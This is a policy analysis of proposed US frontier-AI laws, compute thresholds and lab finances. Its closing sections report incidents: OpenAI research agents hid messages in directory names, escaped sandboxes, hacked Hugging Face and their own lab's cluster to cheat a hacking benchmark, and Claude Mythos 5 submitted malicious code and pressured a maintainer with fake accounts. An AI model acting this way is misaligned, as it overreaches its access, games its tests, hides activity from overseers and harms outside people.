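The bill doesn't require a foreign developer to appoint an agent in the United States. The developer's main contact must answer inquiries but may live abroad and doesn't need authority to accept legal papers for the company. This could matter most in an emergency, because a suspension order takes effect only when the government serves it on the developer. The bill doesn't explain how to serve a company with no American office. In an ordinary lawsuit, service in China goes through the Chinese Ministry of Justice and can take months, but a suspension order is meant for a risk that may be days away.

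A duty to appoint an agent would be easy to add. It would help with developers that want American customers and are willing to register, though a company that ignored registration would probably ignore this duty too.

The government would have a better chance of acting against an American partner. An emergency order binds anyone who knows about it and acts "in concert or participation" with the developer. A cloud company that sells a Chinese developer's model under contract would probably have to stop, but one that had only downloaded the weights could argue that it was acting alone.

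A federal law would avoid some of the limits on state courts. In *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), the Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment, which governs federal power, does not impose the same limits on jurisdiction that the Fourteenth Amendment imposes on the states. Congress also has express power over foreign commerce, so the objection that a single state is interfering in foreign affairs would no longer apply. Collecting a fine from a company with no American property would still be as difficult under a federal law as under a state one.

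### Overriding state laws

H.R. 9925 would preempt state law by barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in outside audits, incident reporting and disclosures about catastrophic risk. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets.

The June draft would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It also covered more subjects than H.R. 9925. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft would have reached California's law on training-data summaries and part of its law on marking AI-generated content. At a debate in December, Utah state representative Doug Fiefia objected to the three-year period because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists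 Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His objection applies even more strongly to H.R. 9925, whose ban on state laws has no end date.

The ban also protects more companies than the bill regulates. It applies to state rules for anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, with no compute threshold. A developer that released a dangerous model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP would have no federal duties, and no state could require it to publish a framework or report an incident. The Under Secretary could not lower the bill's threshold, so only a new act of Congress could close this gap.

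States could still enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, so California's suit against OpenAI, which relies on such laws, could probably continue. States could also regulate how companies and individuals use AI, protect minors, and set conditions for their own purchases.

Earlier federal attempts to preempt state AI laws had achieved little by late 2026. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The same article reports that EPIC disputes the administration's power to override state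 law without Congress.

On November 19, 2026, Trahan proposed replacing the ban with a federal minimum. States could keep laws that protect the public more than the federal law does, but the federal law would override weaker ones. This would let states cover developers below 10^26 FLOP if courts accepted that a law covering more companies is more protective.

The comparison could be difficult when each law is stricter about different companies. Illinois would require an audit of the industrial group with $20 billion in revenue and $800 million in AI spending, while H.R. 9925 would not. H.R. 9925 would require an audit of a lab with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending over three years, while Illinois would not. Courts could compare the laws one duty at a time and let both audit requirements stand, but companies would then have to follow two sets of definitions.

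### Small developers and the supply of auditors

The sponsors say the tiers protect smaller companies. Rep. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the bill, argues that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The industry also cites small companies in its case for a single national standard. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said at the December debate that conflicting state rules could be especially costly for them, Keith reports.

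Size tiers can also hurt the smaller developers they exempt. If customers come to see approval by a licensed verifier as a mark of quality, they may prefer the very large developers that have it. Smaller and open-source labs have already raised a similar concern, that the government's voluntary scheme could favour "government-approved" models. H.R. 9925 doesn't require smaller developers to hire a licensed verifier, but it also doesn't give them a way to obtain an equivalent approval at lower cost.

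The shortage of auditors may be a more immediate problem. Once the government has licensed a verifier that can take on a client, the bill gives very large developers at least a year to hire a licensed verifier. It also lets verifiers subcontract specialised work and requires a yearly report to Congress on whether there are enough verifiers.

The ordinary compliance audit has none of these allowances. Large and very large developers would have to hire an auditor within a year of the law's passage, even if too few qualified firms existed. The auditor also needs experience with experts in frontier-model safety. A company with $60 million in revenue would compete for the same people as one with $60 billion, and it could face daily fines if it found none. A simple remedy would be to delay the duty for large developers until the very large ones had completed their first audits.

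Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the licensed-verifier model, wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. It also expects competition to improve the supply and quality of verifiers. That may happen in time, but with perhaps a handful of very large developers as clients, a new verifier could depend heavily on one or two of them for its income. The bill bars verifiers from having conflicts of interest and lets the government revoke their licences, but a verifier may still be reluctant to lose its main client.

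### Other federal approaches

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a simpler criterion in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require anyone developing a system above 10^26 FLOP to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing it. Both hypothetical labs would have the same duties, regardless of revenue or spending. This would close the gap for rich labs without customers, but it would put the heaviest duty on a start-up that has just crossed the compute threshold.

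The voluntary federal reviews that President Trump ordered in June 2026 select models by what they can do, rather than by their developers' revenue and spending. Officials presented the scheme to a small group of companies at the White House in August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a developer can give the government a new model for up to 30 days before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and the benchmarks may be classified.

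The administration has not published its criteria, so companies can't plan for them and the public can't tell whether officials apply them evenly. Accounts from people familiar with the scheme suggest that it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, but that neither phrase is clearly defined.

The scheme also appears to leave out open-weight models. As Nolan points out, this would exclude the releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot that worry Washington most. A review before release would be more useful for an open-weight model than for a closed one, since the developer can't withdraw an open-weight model once it is out. But a Chinese developer would have little reason to hand an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency, and a voluntary scheme could not force it to.

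Trahan argues that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, where the public can question it. H.R. 9925 would place the new office in the Commerce Department and set the coverage tests in the statute. It would also make the Secretary's emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The voluntary reviews could continue, but officials could not use them to block a release because of such a risk.

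### The bill in Congress

H.R. 9925 went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to Saxena. By the start of December there was no public sign that either would happen before the end of the session, and Trahan was rewriting the bill.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would weaken preemption and require more incident reporting. It would also add disclosures and audits covering recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop its own successors while people do little of the work. Trahan had released a summary but not the full text by late November. If the new duties apply only to large developers, they would not cover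 the lab with $40 million in revenue and $3 billion in spending, even if it used all its models for AI research.

Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Rep. Frank Pallone of New Jersey is in line to lead the Energy and Commerce Committee (Keith, 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*). A floor on state laws has a better chance under that majority than the original ban, but the bill would still need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, where Democrats will hold 56 seats, and then President Trump's signature.

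## Anthropic's compute disclosure and the case for a different line

The state laws and the FRONTIER Act all set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less compute than that. A law with this threshold can therefore miss the kind of model it was meant to cover.

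### The statements of December 4

Two of Anthropic's co-founders made the disclosure on the same day. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) mainly discusses whether labs could slow AI development by agreeing on limits for pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how far off its predictions are. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, added that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high, though he still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

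Sam McCandlish drew the conclusions for regulation in a post on X, which the Chinese site ITHome summarises in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* ("Anthropic says most of this year's Claude models used under 10^26 FLOP to train"). McCandlish argued that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, and that progress could speed up further as AI takes over more of the research, even if training runs stay the same size. Labs usually keep their training compute figures secret from competitors. McCandlish accepted that publishing them would have a downside for Anthropic but thought the issue was too important to stay silent.

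The total includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that cites a clarification from McCandlish. California also counts this training. The European Commission would add the compute used to generate private synthetic data, so the same model could have a higher total under the Commission's method than under California's.

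The word "most" in the disclosure allows for Anthropic's best models being above the line. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that its largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too.

Even so, it would have surprised many people in 2025. That March, Willison (2025) reported on his blog that Anthropic had said Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and that future models would be much bigger. Legislators who chose 10^26 a few months later could reasonably have expected the next generations to cross that threshold.

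Anthropic remains a frontier developer under California's law if it has trained, or begun training, one model above the compute line. But the law requires a release report only for frontier models, so Anthropic could release most of its 2026 models without a report. It publishes these reports anyway. An equally efficient lab that never used more than 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model would have no duties under the law.

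### The Hugging Face models

McCandlish also connected the threshold to OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face in July. According to ITHome's account of his post, relying on 10^26 FLOP alone had left the incident outside regulation. He appears to have taken this claim from a recent California review, probably the one Governor Gavin Newsom released on November 18. The claim implies that the models were below the threshold, but it is weak evidence, because McCandlish conceded that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training data, and ITHome gives no compute figure for OpenAI's models.

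The compute threshold is only one possible reason SB 53 did not apply. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) points to another, the law's narrow definition of an incident. Under that definition, OpenAI might have had nothing to report even if both models had used 10^27 FLOP.

California's review addresses the definition. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026), the report would extend disclosure to losses of control like the one in July. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also proposes baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". Taken literally, that would remove the size tests, although any bill would presumably restore some of them.

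### Why compute predicts less than it did

Heim and Koessler already considered compute a crude proxy in 2024, and the link between a model's training compute and its abilities has weakened since.

Better algorithms are the simplest cause. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the compute needed to match a given model after t years is:

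C(t) = C(0) ÷ 6^t

The table applies this to a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today, assuming each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second and rents for the same price as in Heim and Koessler's estimate.

| | Compute for the same ability | Chips needed for a 90-day run | Chip rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | $70 million |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 5,400 | $12 million |
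| After two years | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 900 | $2 million |

After two years, the equivalent model would be well below even the EU's threshold. This also weakens one of compute's main advantages as a measure, which is that outsiders can check it. A cluster of 32,000 chips is hard to hide, but many companies and universities could assemble one of 900. backslashN raises the concern that international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters may fail for this reason.

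Sixfold is an average and may not apply to every developer. Some improvements work only in very large runs, and a lab has to learn of a new method before it can use it. The pace can also change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models and found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The loss figures alone can't show how much of the speedup came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

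Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes, has loosened the link further. Kaplan compared models' pretraining loss with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. ITHome gives the figures for four OpenAI models in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* (2026) ("Anthropic responds to OpenAI's 'AI speed limit' initiative"):

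| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, which measures a model's error in predicting text, yet o3 scored 22 points higher. A limit on loss would have restricted GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

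These figures concern loss, so they don't translate directly into compute. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning in a model's total, and a law that did so would capture some of the difference between o3 and GPT-4o. But if an operation used for reinforcement learning adds more ability than one used for pretraining, two models with the same total can differ greatly in ability. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup began roughly when labs turned to reinforcement learning.

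A limit also changes how developers try to improve their models. Kaplan warned that capping pretraining alone would encourage labs to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's second concern, that labs could use the waiting time to find better training methods. A compute threshold similarly encourages developers just below it to look for improvements that don't add to their total compute.

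Distillation is one such improvement, since the Commission doesn't count the larger model's compute toward the smaller model's total. It is also an example of what ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. Followers can copy methods that others have paid to test, and buy the same training tasks at a lower price. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs are six or seven months behind American ones and would be 13 or 14 months behind without this help. A follower's training compute therefore understates the research behind its model.

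Finally, a model can do more if it gets more computation when someone uses it. It can reason for longer, try many solutions, or run as a team of agents. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters per token, so that each token costs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP. A thousand copies that each produce ten million tokens use:

1,000 × 10^7 × (2 × 10^11) = 2 × 10^21 FLOP

Compute equal to 1/50,000 of a 10^26 FLOP training run could be enough for a long, coordinated cyberattack, yet none of it counts as training compute. Two customers with the same model can therefore have systems of very different power, and a threshold based only on training compute doesn't distinguish between them.

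### A threshold of 10^25 FLOP

The easiest change is to lower the compute threshold. According to ITHome, McCandlish said Anthropic had described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that since June 2026 it had recommended 10^25 for large developers. The EU already uses 10^25, so most companies that sell in Europe have to calculate whether their models exceed it.

A tenfold cut in the threshold would cover the 2026 Claude models that used between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, but it would soon be outdated. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, in about 15 months a lab could match today's 10^26 model with less than 10^25 FLOP. To keep covering the same level of ability, an agency would have to lower the threshold repeatedly, which the FRONTIER Act would not allow.

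A lower line also covers more models. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from April 2025, gives these 90% ranges for the total by the end of 2028:

| Threshold | Models forecast to exceed it by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 45 to 148 |

The forecast depends partly on outside estimates of training compute. If those estimates were too high for other labs as well as Anthropic, the real totals may be lower. The forecast also counts models rather than companies, and a few large developers could account for many of those models. An agency would therefore have fewer frameworks to read than the number of models in the forecast, but it would have more release reports than frameworks.

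Kumar and Manning also considered a line that moves with the frontier. If a law covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, they expected about 14 to 16 new models to qualify each year through 2028, which would keep the regulator's workload steady. But a developer can't tell whether it is within a factor of ten of a competitor's secret total, so the regulator would need to collect everyone's figures and announce the line. The line would also rise whenever one company trained a much larger model, which could release an efficient lab from its duties even as its models improved.

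A 10^25 line on its own would burden small companies. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a training run of that size costs about $7 million, which a start-up can afford. If the law required outside audits, an audit could cost nearly as much as the training, so the law would need a second condition to spare such companies.

### Testing what a model can do

A capability test would cover a model if it could, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended network. This comes closest to measuring the danger that the laws address, and it would apply regardless of how much compute was used to train the model. The 2025 *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* favoured a similar approach. According to Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*, it supported considering evaluations of risk and a model's "downstream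 footprint", roughly how widely people use it, alongside its size. SB 53, passed that September, used only compute and revenue.

Timing is the main difficulty. A developer can estimate compute before a training run, but it can test a model's abilities only once there is a model to test. By then employees may already be using the model, and someone may have stolen it. A developer also wouldn't know whether the law covered its next model until it had paid for the test. The result depends on how hard the testers try and what tools they give the model, and a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

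The Trump administration's voluntary reviews rely on a narrow test that can miss risky models. A classified benchmark of cyber capability triggers the reviews, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). The same article mentions GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model that OpenAI restricted over biosecurity worries. A model like that might score too low on hacking to trigger a review, even though its maker considers it too risky for general release.

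Officials and developers can also disagree about what a result means. In June 2026 the White House used export controls to shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after learning of a way around Fable's safeguards. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #173* that the method was simply to ask the model to fix some code, and that the demonstration exposed only flaws that two other models could easily identify. A model must be able to find a weakness to repair it, so a cyber test will also pick out models that are useful for defence.

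These problems are less serious if regulators filter by compute first and then apply the test, as Heim and Koessler suggested. Developers above 10^25 FLOP could have a basic duty to test each model, and the heavier duties would apply only to those whose models reached a dangerous level. The regulator would still know nothing about models below the compute threshold, so it would have to lower the threshold as algorithms improved.

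### Covering the company

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan make the case for regulating companies instead of models in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, which the Carnegie Endowment published in June 2025. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A law that covers individual models needs a feature to identify the dangerous ones, and training compute is becoming a worse guide as labs rely more on reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use.
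2. Much of the risk comes from what a company does across all its models. It may use an unreleased model for its own research, store weights and research secrets badly, or give its safety staff too little authority. A document about one released model covers little of this.
3. The law should therefore examine the company's practices as a whole, much as bank regulators examine a bank as well as its individual loans.
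4. Spending on AI research and development is a suitable trigger, with $1 billion a year as an example. It identifies the companies with the means to push the frontier and spares start-ups and universities.

The second step is the strongest. The same people protect a company's models and the same managers decide when to release them, whether a model is a little under a compute threshold or a little over. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's test environment and monitoring mattered as much as the size of either model. A company rule would cover these practices from the start, and a lab could not avoid it by splitting its training into smaller runs.

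SB 53 partly regulates companies rather than individual models, since it requires a large developer to have a company-wide framework. But a developer becomes covered only by training a frontier model, and most of its duties concern such models.

The hardest case for Ball and Ramakrishnan is an efficient lab that spends little. Suppose it spends $200 million a year and trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. After a year in which training efficiency improved sixfold, that compute can train a model that would have needed 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP a year earlier, enough to cross the American threshold. A $1 billion spending trigger would exclude the lab however dangerous its model was.

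One reply is that a small, efficient lab will usually follow the leaders. If the biggest spenders reach each dangerous ability first, rules for those companies give the government some warning before cheaper versions appear. ChinaTalk's estimate of a six- or seven-month lag suggests that this warning might be short. The government could use it to prepare defences but would gain no power over the small lab. If efficient labs began to reach new abilities first, the government would get no warning.

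A spending threshold can also bring in the wrong companies. A carmaker might spend $2 billion a year on self-driving software and never train a general-purpose model. Accountants would have to decide whether a chip, a salary or a data centre counts as AI research, and their decision might move a company across the line. Research is cheaper in some countries than in others, so $1 billion would pay for a smaller operation in California than in Hangzhou.

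Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for combining a company trigger with a condition on models, which would deal with the carmaker. Ball now works at OpenAI, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026). Almost any of these rules would cover OpenAI, so it has more to gain from light duties than from a particular trigger.

### Anthropic's June framework

Anthropic proposed a combination of this kind in its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June and aimed mainly at the US federal government. The proposal would cover a developer if it trains models above 10^25 FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. In symbols, with C for compute, R for yearly AI revenue and S for yearly AI research spending:

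C > 10^25 FLOP and (R > $500 million or S > $1 billion)

Anthropic's rule differs from the FRONTIER Act's tiers mainly in that a lab can qualify on either revenue or spending. The table applies this rule, and a version that requires both, to four hypothetical labs.

| Lab | Largest model | AI revenue | AI research spending | If both are required | Anthropic's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well funded, few sales | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | $20 million | $2 billion | Missed | Covered |
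| Strong sales, modest research | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | $800 million | $600 million | Missed | Covered |
| Large in every respect | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | $6 billion | $9 billion | Covered | Covered |
| Efficient and small | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | $50 million | $200 million | Missed | Missed |

The well-funded lab could lose control of a model even if it had no customers. The lab with strong sales has less research money but many users, so misuse is the greater worry there. Either risk alone is a good reason to cover a lab. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the state laws and the FRONTIER Act would cover neither.

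Anthropic's rule can still miss a lab that trains dangerous models efficiently. Anthropic acknowledges in its framework that such models may become cheaper to train and that a capability threshold may eventually make sense. The framework also calls for a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year. That is roughly fast enough for a threshold that loses its value in 15 months, provided that the agency can lower the threshold itself rather than only recommend a change. The framework mentions agency rulemaking but doesn't specify how far that power extends, and it calls for courts and procedures to limit the agency's discretion.

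Counting only revenue derived from AI would also narrow coverage. A retailer with $50 billion in sales and a small AI team could count as a large developer under the state laws if it trained a big enough model, but it would probably fall outside Anthropic's rule. That seems right, but the revenue test is harder to apply to a search company that uses AI to sell more advertising, because someone has to decide how much of the advertising income comes from AI. The scope provisions also lack a rule on affiliates, so a group could put $700 million of research spending in each of two subsidiaries and argue that neither had passed $1 billion.

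Unlike the state laws, the framework has no lower tier. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and $400 million in research spending that trained a 3 × 10^26 FLOP model would have to publish a report on the model under California's law, but would have no duties under Anthropic's proposal. Anthropic opposes preemption unless the federal regime is at least as rigorous as the strongest measures in its framework. But if Congress adopted the framework's scope and overrode the state laws, the start-up would lose the duties it has now.

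Anthropic has an interest in the result because it would pay for compliance and compete with companies that might not. McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between 10^25 and 10^26. That is plausible, but outsiders would need the other labs' figures to check it. Mowshowitz supported the proposed duties on developers but objected that they were "not ambitious".

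The framework's definition of a reportable incident is one example, since it closely follows the narrow one in SB 53. Anthropic published the framework a month before the Hugging Face attack. Under that definition, OpenAI might not have had to report what its models did, even if they had been above the 10^25 line.

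## OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies built around AI models

OpenAI and Anthropic make the highest-rated models, and their revenue and spending far exceed the thresholds in any frontier law. Revenue and spending tests matter more for the other AI labs, some of which have raised billions of dollars from investors but have no products to sell.

### Finances and coverage

Anthropic's finances are easier to check than OpenAI's because Anthropic has sold shares to the public. It priced its offering on November 18 at $83 a share, which would bring the company about $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027. OpenAI's figures therefore come mostly from documents journalists have seen.

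| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $13.1 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Research spending | At least $5.9 billion on compute, first half of 2026 | $19.2 billion, all of 2025 |

The quarterly results come from Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* and Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. The research figures are not directly comparable because OpenAI's, from TechSpot, covers all research and development, while Anthropic's, an estimate from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, covers computing for training, research and internal use but not salaries.

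The states' revenue threshold is $500 million a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in that much about every three days and OpenAI about every five. Neither company publishes the training compute of its largest models, but both have written separate frameworks for regulators, so both evidently expect the laws to cover them.

OpenAI would also belong in the top tier of the FRONTIER Act, which requires more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over 36 months. According to TechSpot, it earned $16.8 billion and spent $27 billion on research and development in 2024 and 2025 alone.

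Anthropic easily meets the revenue condition, but its research spending has to be estimated. Tom's Hardware's estimates for the first halves of 2025 and 2026 add up to $7.1 billion. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* gives the increase in computing costs over the nine months to September, which implies costs of about $9.8 billion in the third quarter. If 30% of that went to research, the total passes $10 billion without counting salaries or the other 21 months in the window.

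### Why they might come first

In mid-November Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. If dangerous abilities usually appear first in the leading models, a regulator that starts with these two companies will see those abilities earliest. But the head start may be short. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI predicted that many other developers' models, including open-source ones, would soon have comparable hacking abilities.

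The labs are also automating their own research. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model research and development in August 2026, up from almost nothing in February. "Leading" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, with a human supervising. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company.

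Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the share prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core plan is for AI to build better AI, and that the company will lose to rivals if this fails. An AI agent doing this work may have access to a lab's code and computers long before any customer uses the agent, so rules that apply only from release come too late.

The 26% figure is Anthropic's own estimate, and the company has urged other developers to publish comparable estimates. Until they do, a regulator can't tell whether Anthropic has automated more of its research than its competitors or has only disclosed more.

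### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face grew out of a problem that began two months earlier. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was then training several research models that it did not plan to release. Many of the models' agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without internet access, but could install software through an internal server running a program called Artifactory.

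On May 12 an agent left a note on that server asking other agents for a missing file. Over the next six weeks, agents used the server as a message board, made it send internet requests for them, and gained administrator rights on it. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. The leaders who handled the next stage did not know about the message board.

On July 4 heavy traffic from the agents crashed the server. Security staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and OpenAI resumed its tests. One test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. The company had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

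By July 8 agents had a new message board, with messages hidden in the names of directories. They then went looking for answers to the tasks:

- On July 9 an agent took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, but found nothing useful.
- On July 10 an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed online.
- On July 11 and 12 agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and collected passwords and keys from machines in four regions.
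- Between July 13 and 19 they attacked OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on July 16. An alert at OpenAI on July 19 led the company to link the attack to its own agents the next day. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models had gone to extreme lengths to achieve the narrow goal of finding a solution to the test.

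Most of the agents already had the answers, having worked out how to produce them from public code. But their reasoning logs show that they expected the scoring program to check their method as well. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that about 1,200 agents used the message board between July 7 and 13, and that the agents had a cheat for every ExploitGym task within four hours (summarised in Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face* ("investigation of the OpenAI/Hugging Face hacking incident").

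The episode is strong evidence of poor control at OpenAI. Agents evaded its restrictions for nearly ten weeks, a warning did not reach the people who needed it, and the company restarted tests before it understood what had happened. The episode also shows the weakness of judging a lab by its products, since the model behind most of the attack was never for sale.

The Decoder reports that Anthropic has also disclosed agents escaping sandboxes to cheat, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, so OpenAI isn't necessarily less careful than its competitors. The outside investigation doesn't establish how common such behaviour is at OpenAI. Three people worked there for six days, mostly on a single week that OpenAI had chosen, and they couldn't run the main model, which the company had deactivated.

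### Claude Mythos 5 in a British government test

Anthropic's most serious public incident occurred in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. Claude Mythos 5 had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute described the episode in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) and says no harm resulted.

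In later replays of the scenario, the institute told the model that the target was a real person with no part in the test, but this did not make it attack less often. Yet when researchers asked the model separately about such an attack, it often said that attacking would be harmful. Its training had apparently taught it to give the right answer without making it act on that answer.

Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own assessment that October. The result is better evidence of how the company trained Mythos 5 than of how it contains its models, because the institute ran the test under looser conditions than customers get. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their output more often identified the situation as a test, so some of the improvement may disappear outside a test.

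The public knows about this incident partly because Anthropic let a government body test its model. A lab that refused outside testers and kept few logs would have fewer known incidents, so counting them is a poor way to rank companies until every developer has to report the same kinds of event. How quickly a company noticed a problem, and whether it told the people affected, is better evidence of how well it is run. Regulators can still use incidents to decide what to inspect, and the European Commission reportedly plans to investigate both OpenAI and Anthropic.

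### The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

The US government showed in June 2026 that it can quickly stop an American lab from offering a model. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to cut off foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within hours, Anthropic had disabled both models for every customer, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic works with White House after AI security scare*.

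The legal basis was export control, which governments normally use to keep chips and weapons from foreign adversaries. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. Amazon sells Claude but also makes competing models. David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, said officials acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic refused to fix or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the letter gave no specifics and that the flaw was too narrow to justify a recall.

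A letter was enough because Anthropic has its offices, staff and much of its business in the United States. A developer with none of these there could have ignored it. This is a good practical reason to start with domestic labs, but the episode also shows what can go wrong when a government has the power to stop a model and no rule for using that power.

Anthropic had no published standard to meet. Officials reportedly wanted it to find and patch every way around its safeguards before release, which no developer can promise. Mowshowitz, on thezvi, called even the single fix impossible. The order also left out Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which he said had easily found the same weaknesses.

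The administration's motives were also open to question. In February it had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over military use of the company's models, and in March Anthropic sued the Pentagon. President Trump had also told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Officials may have acted in June only because of the security report, but without a published test, nobody outside the government could check whether they had.

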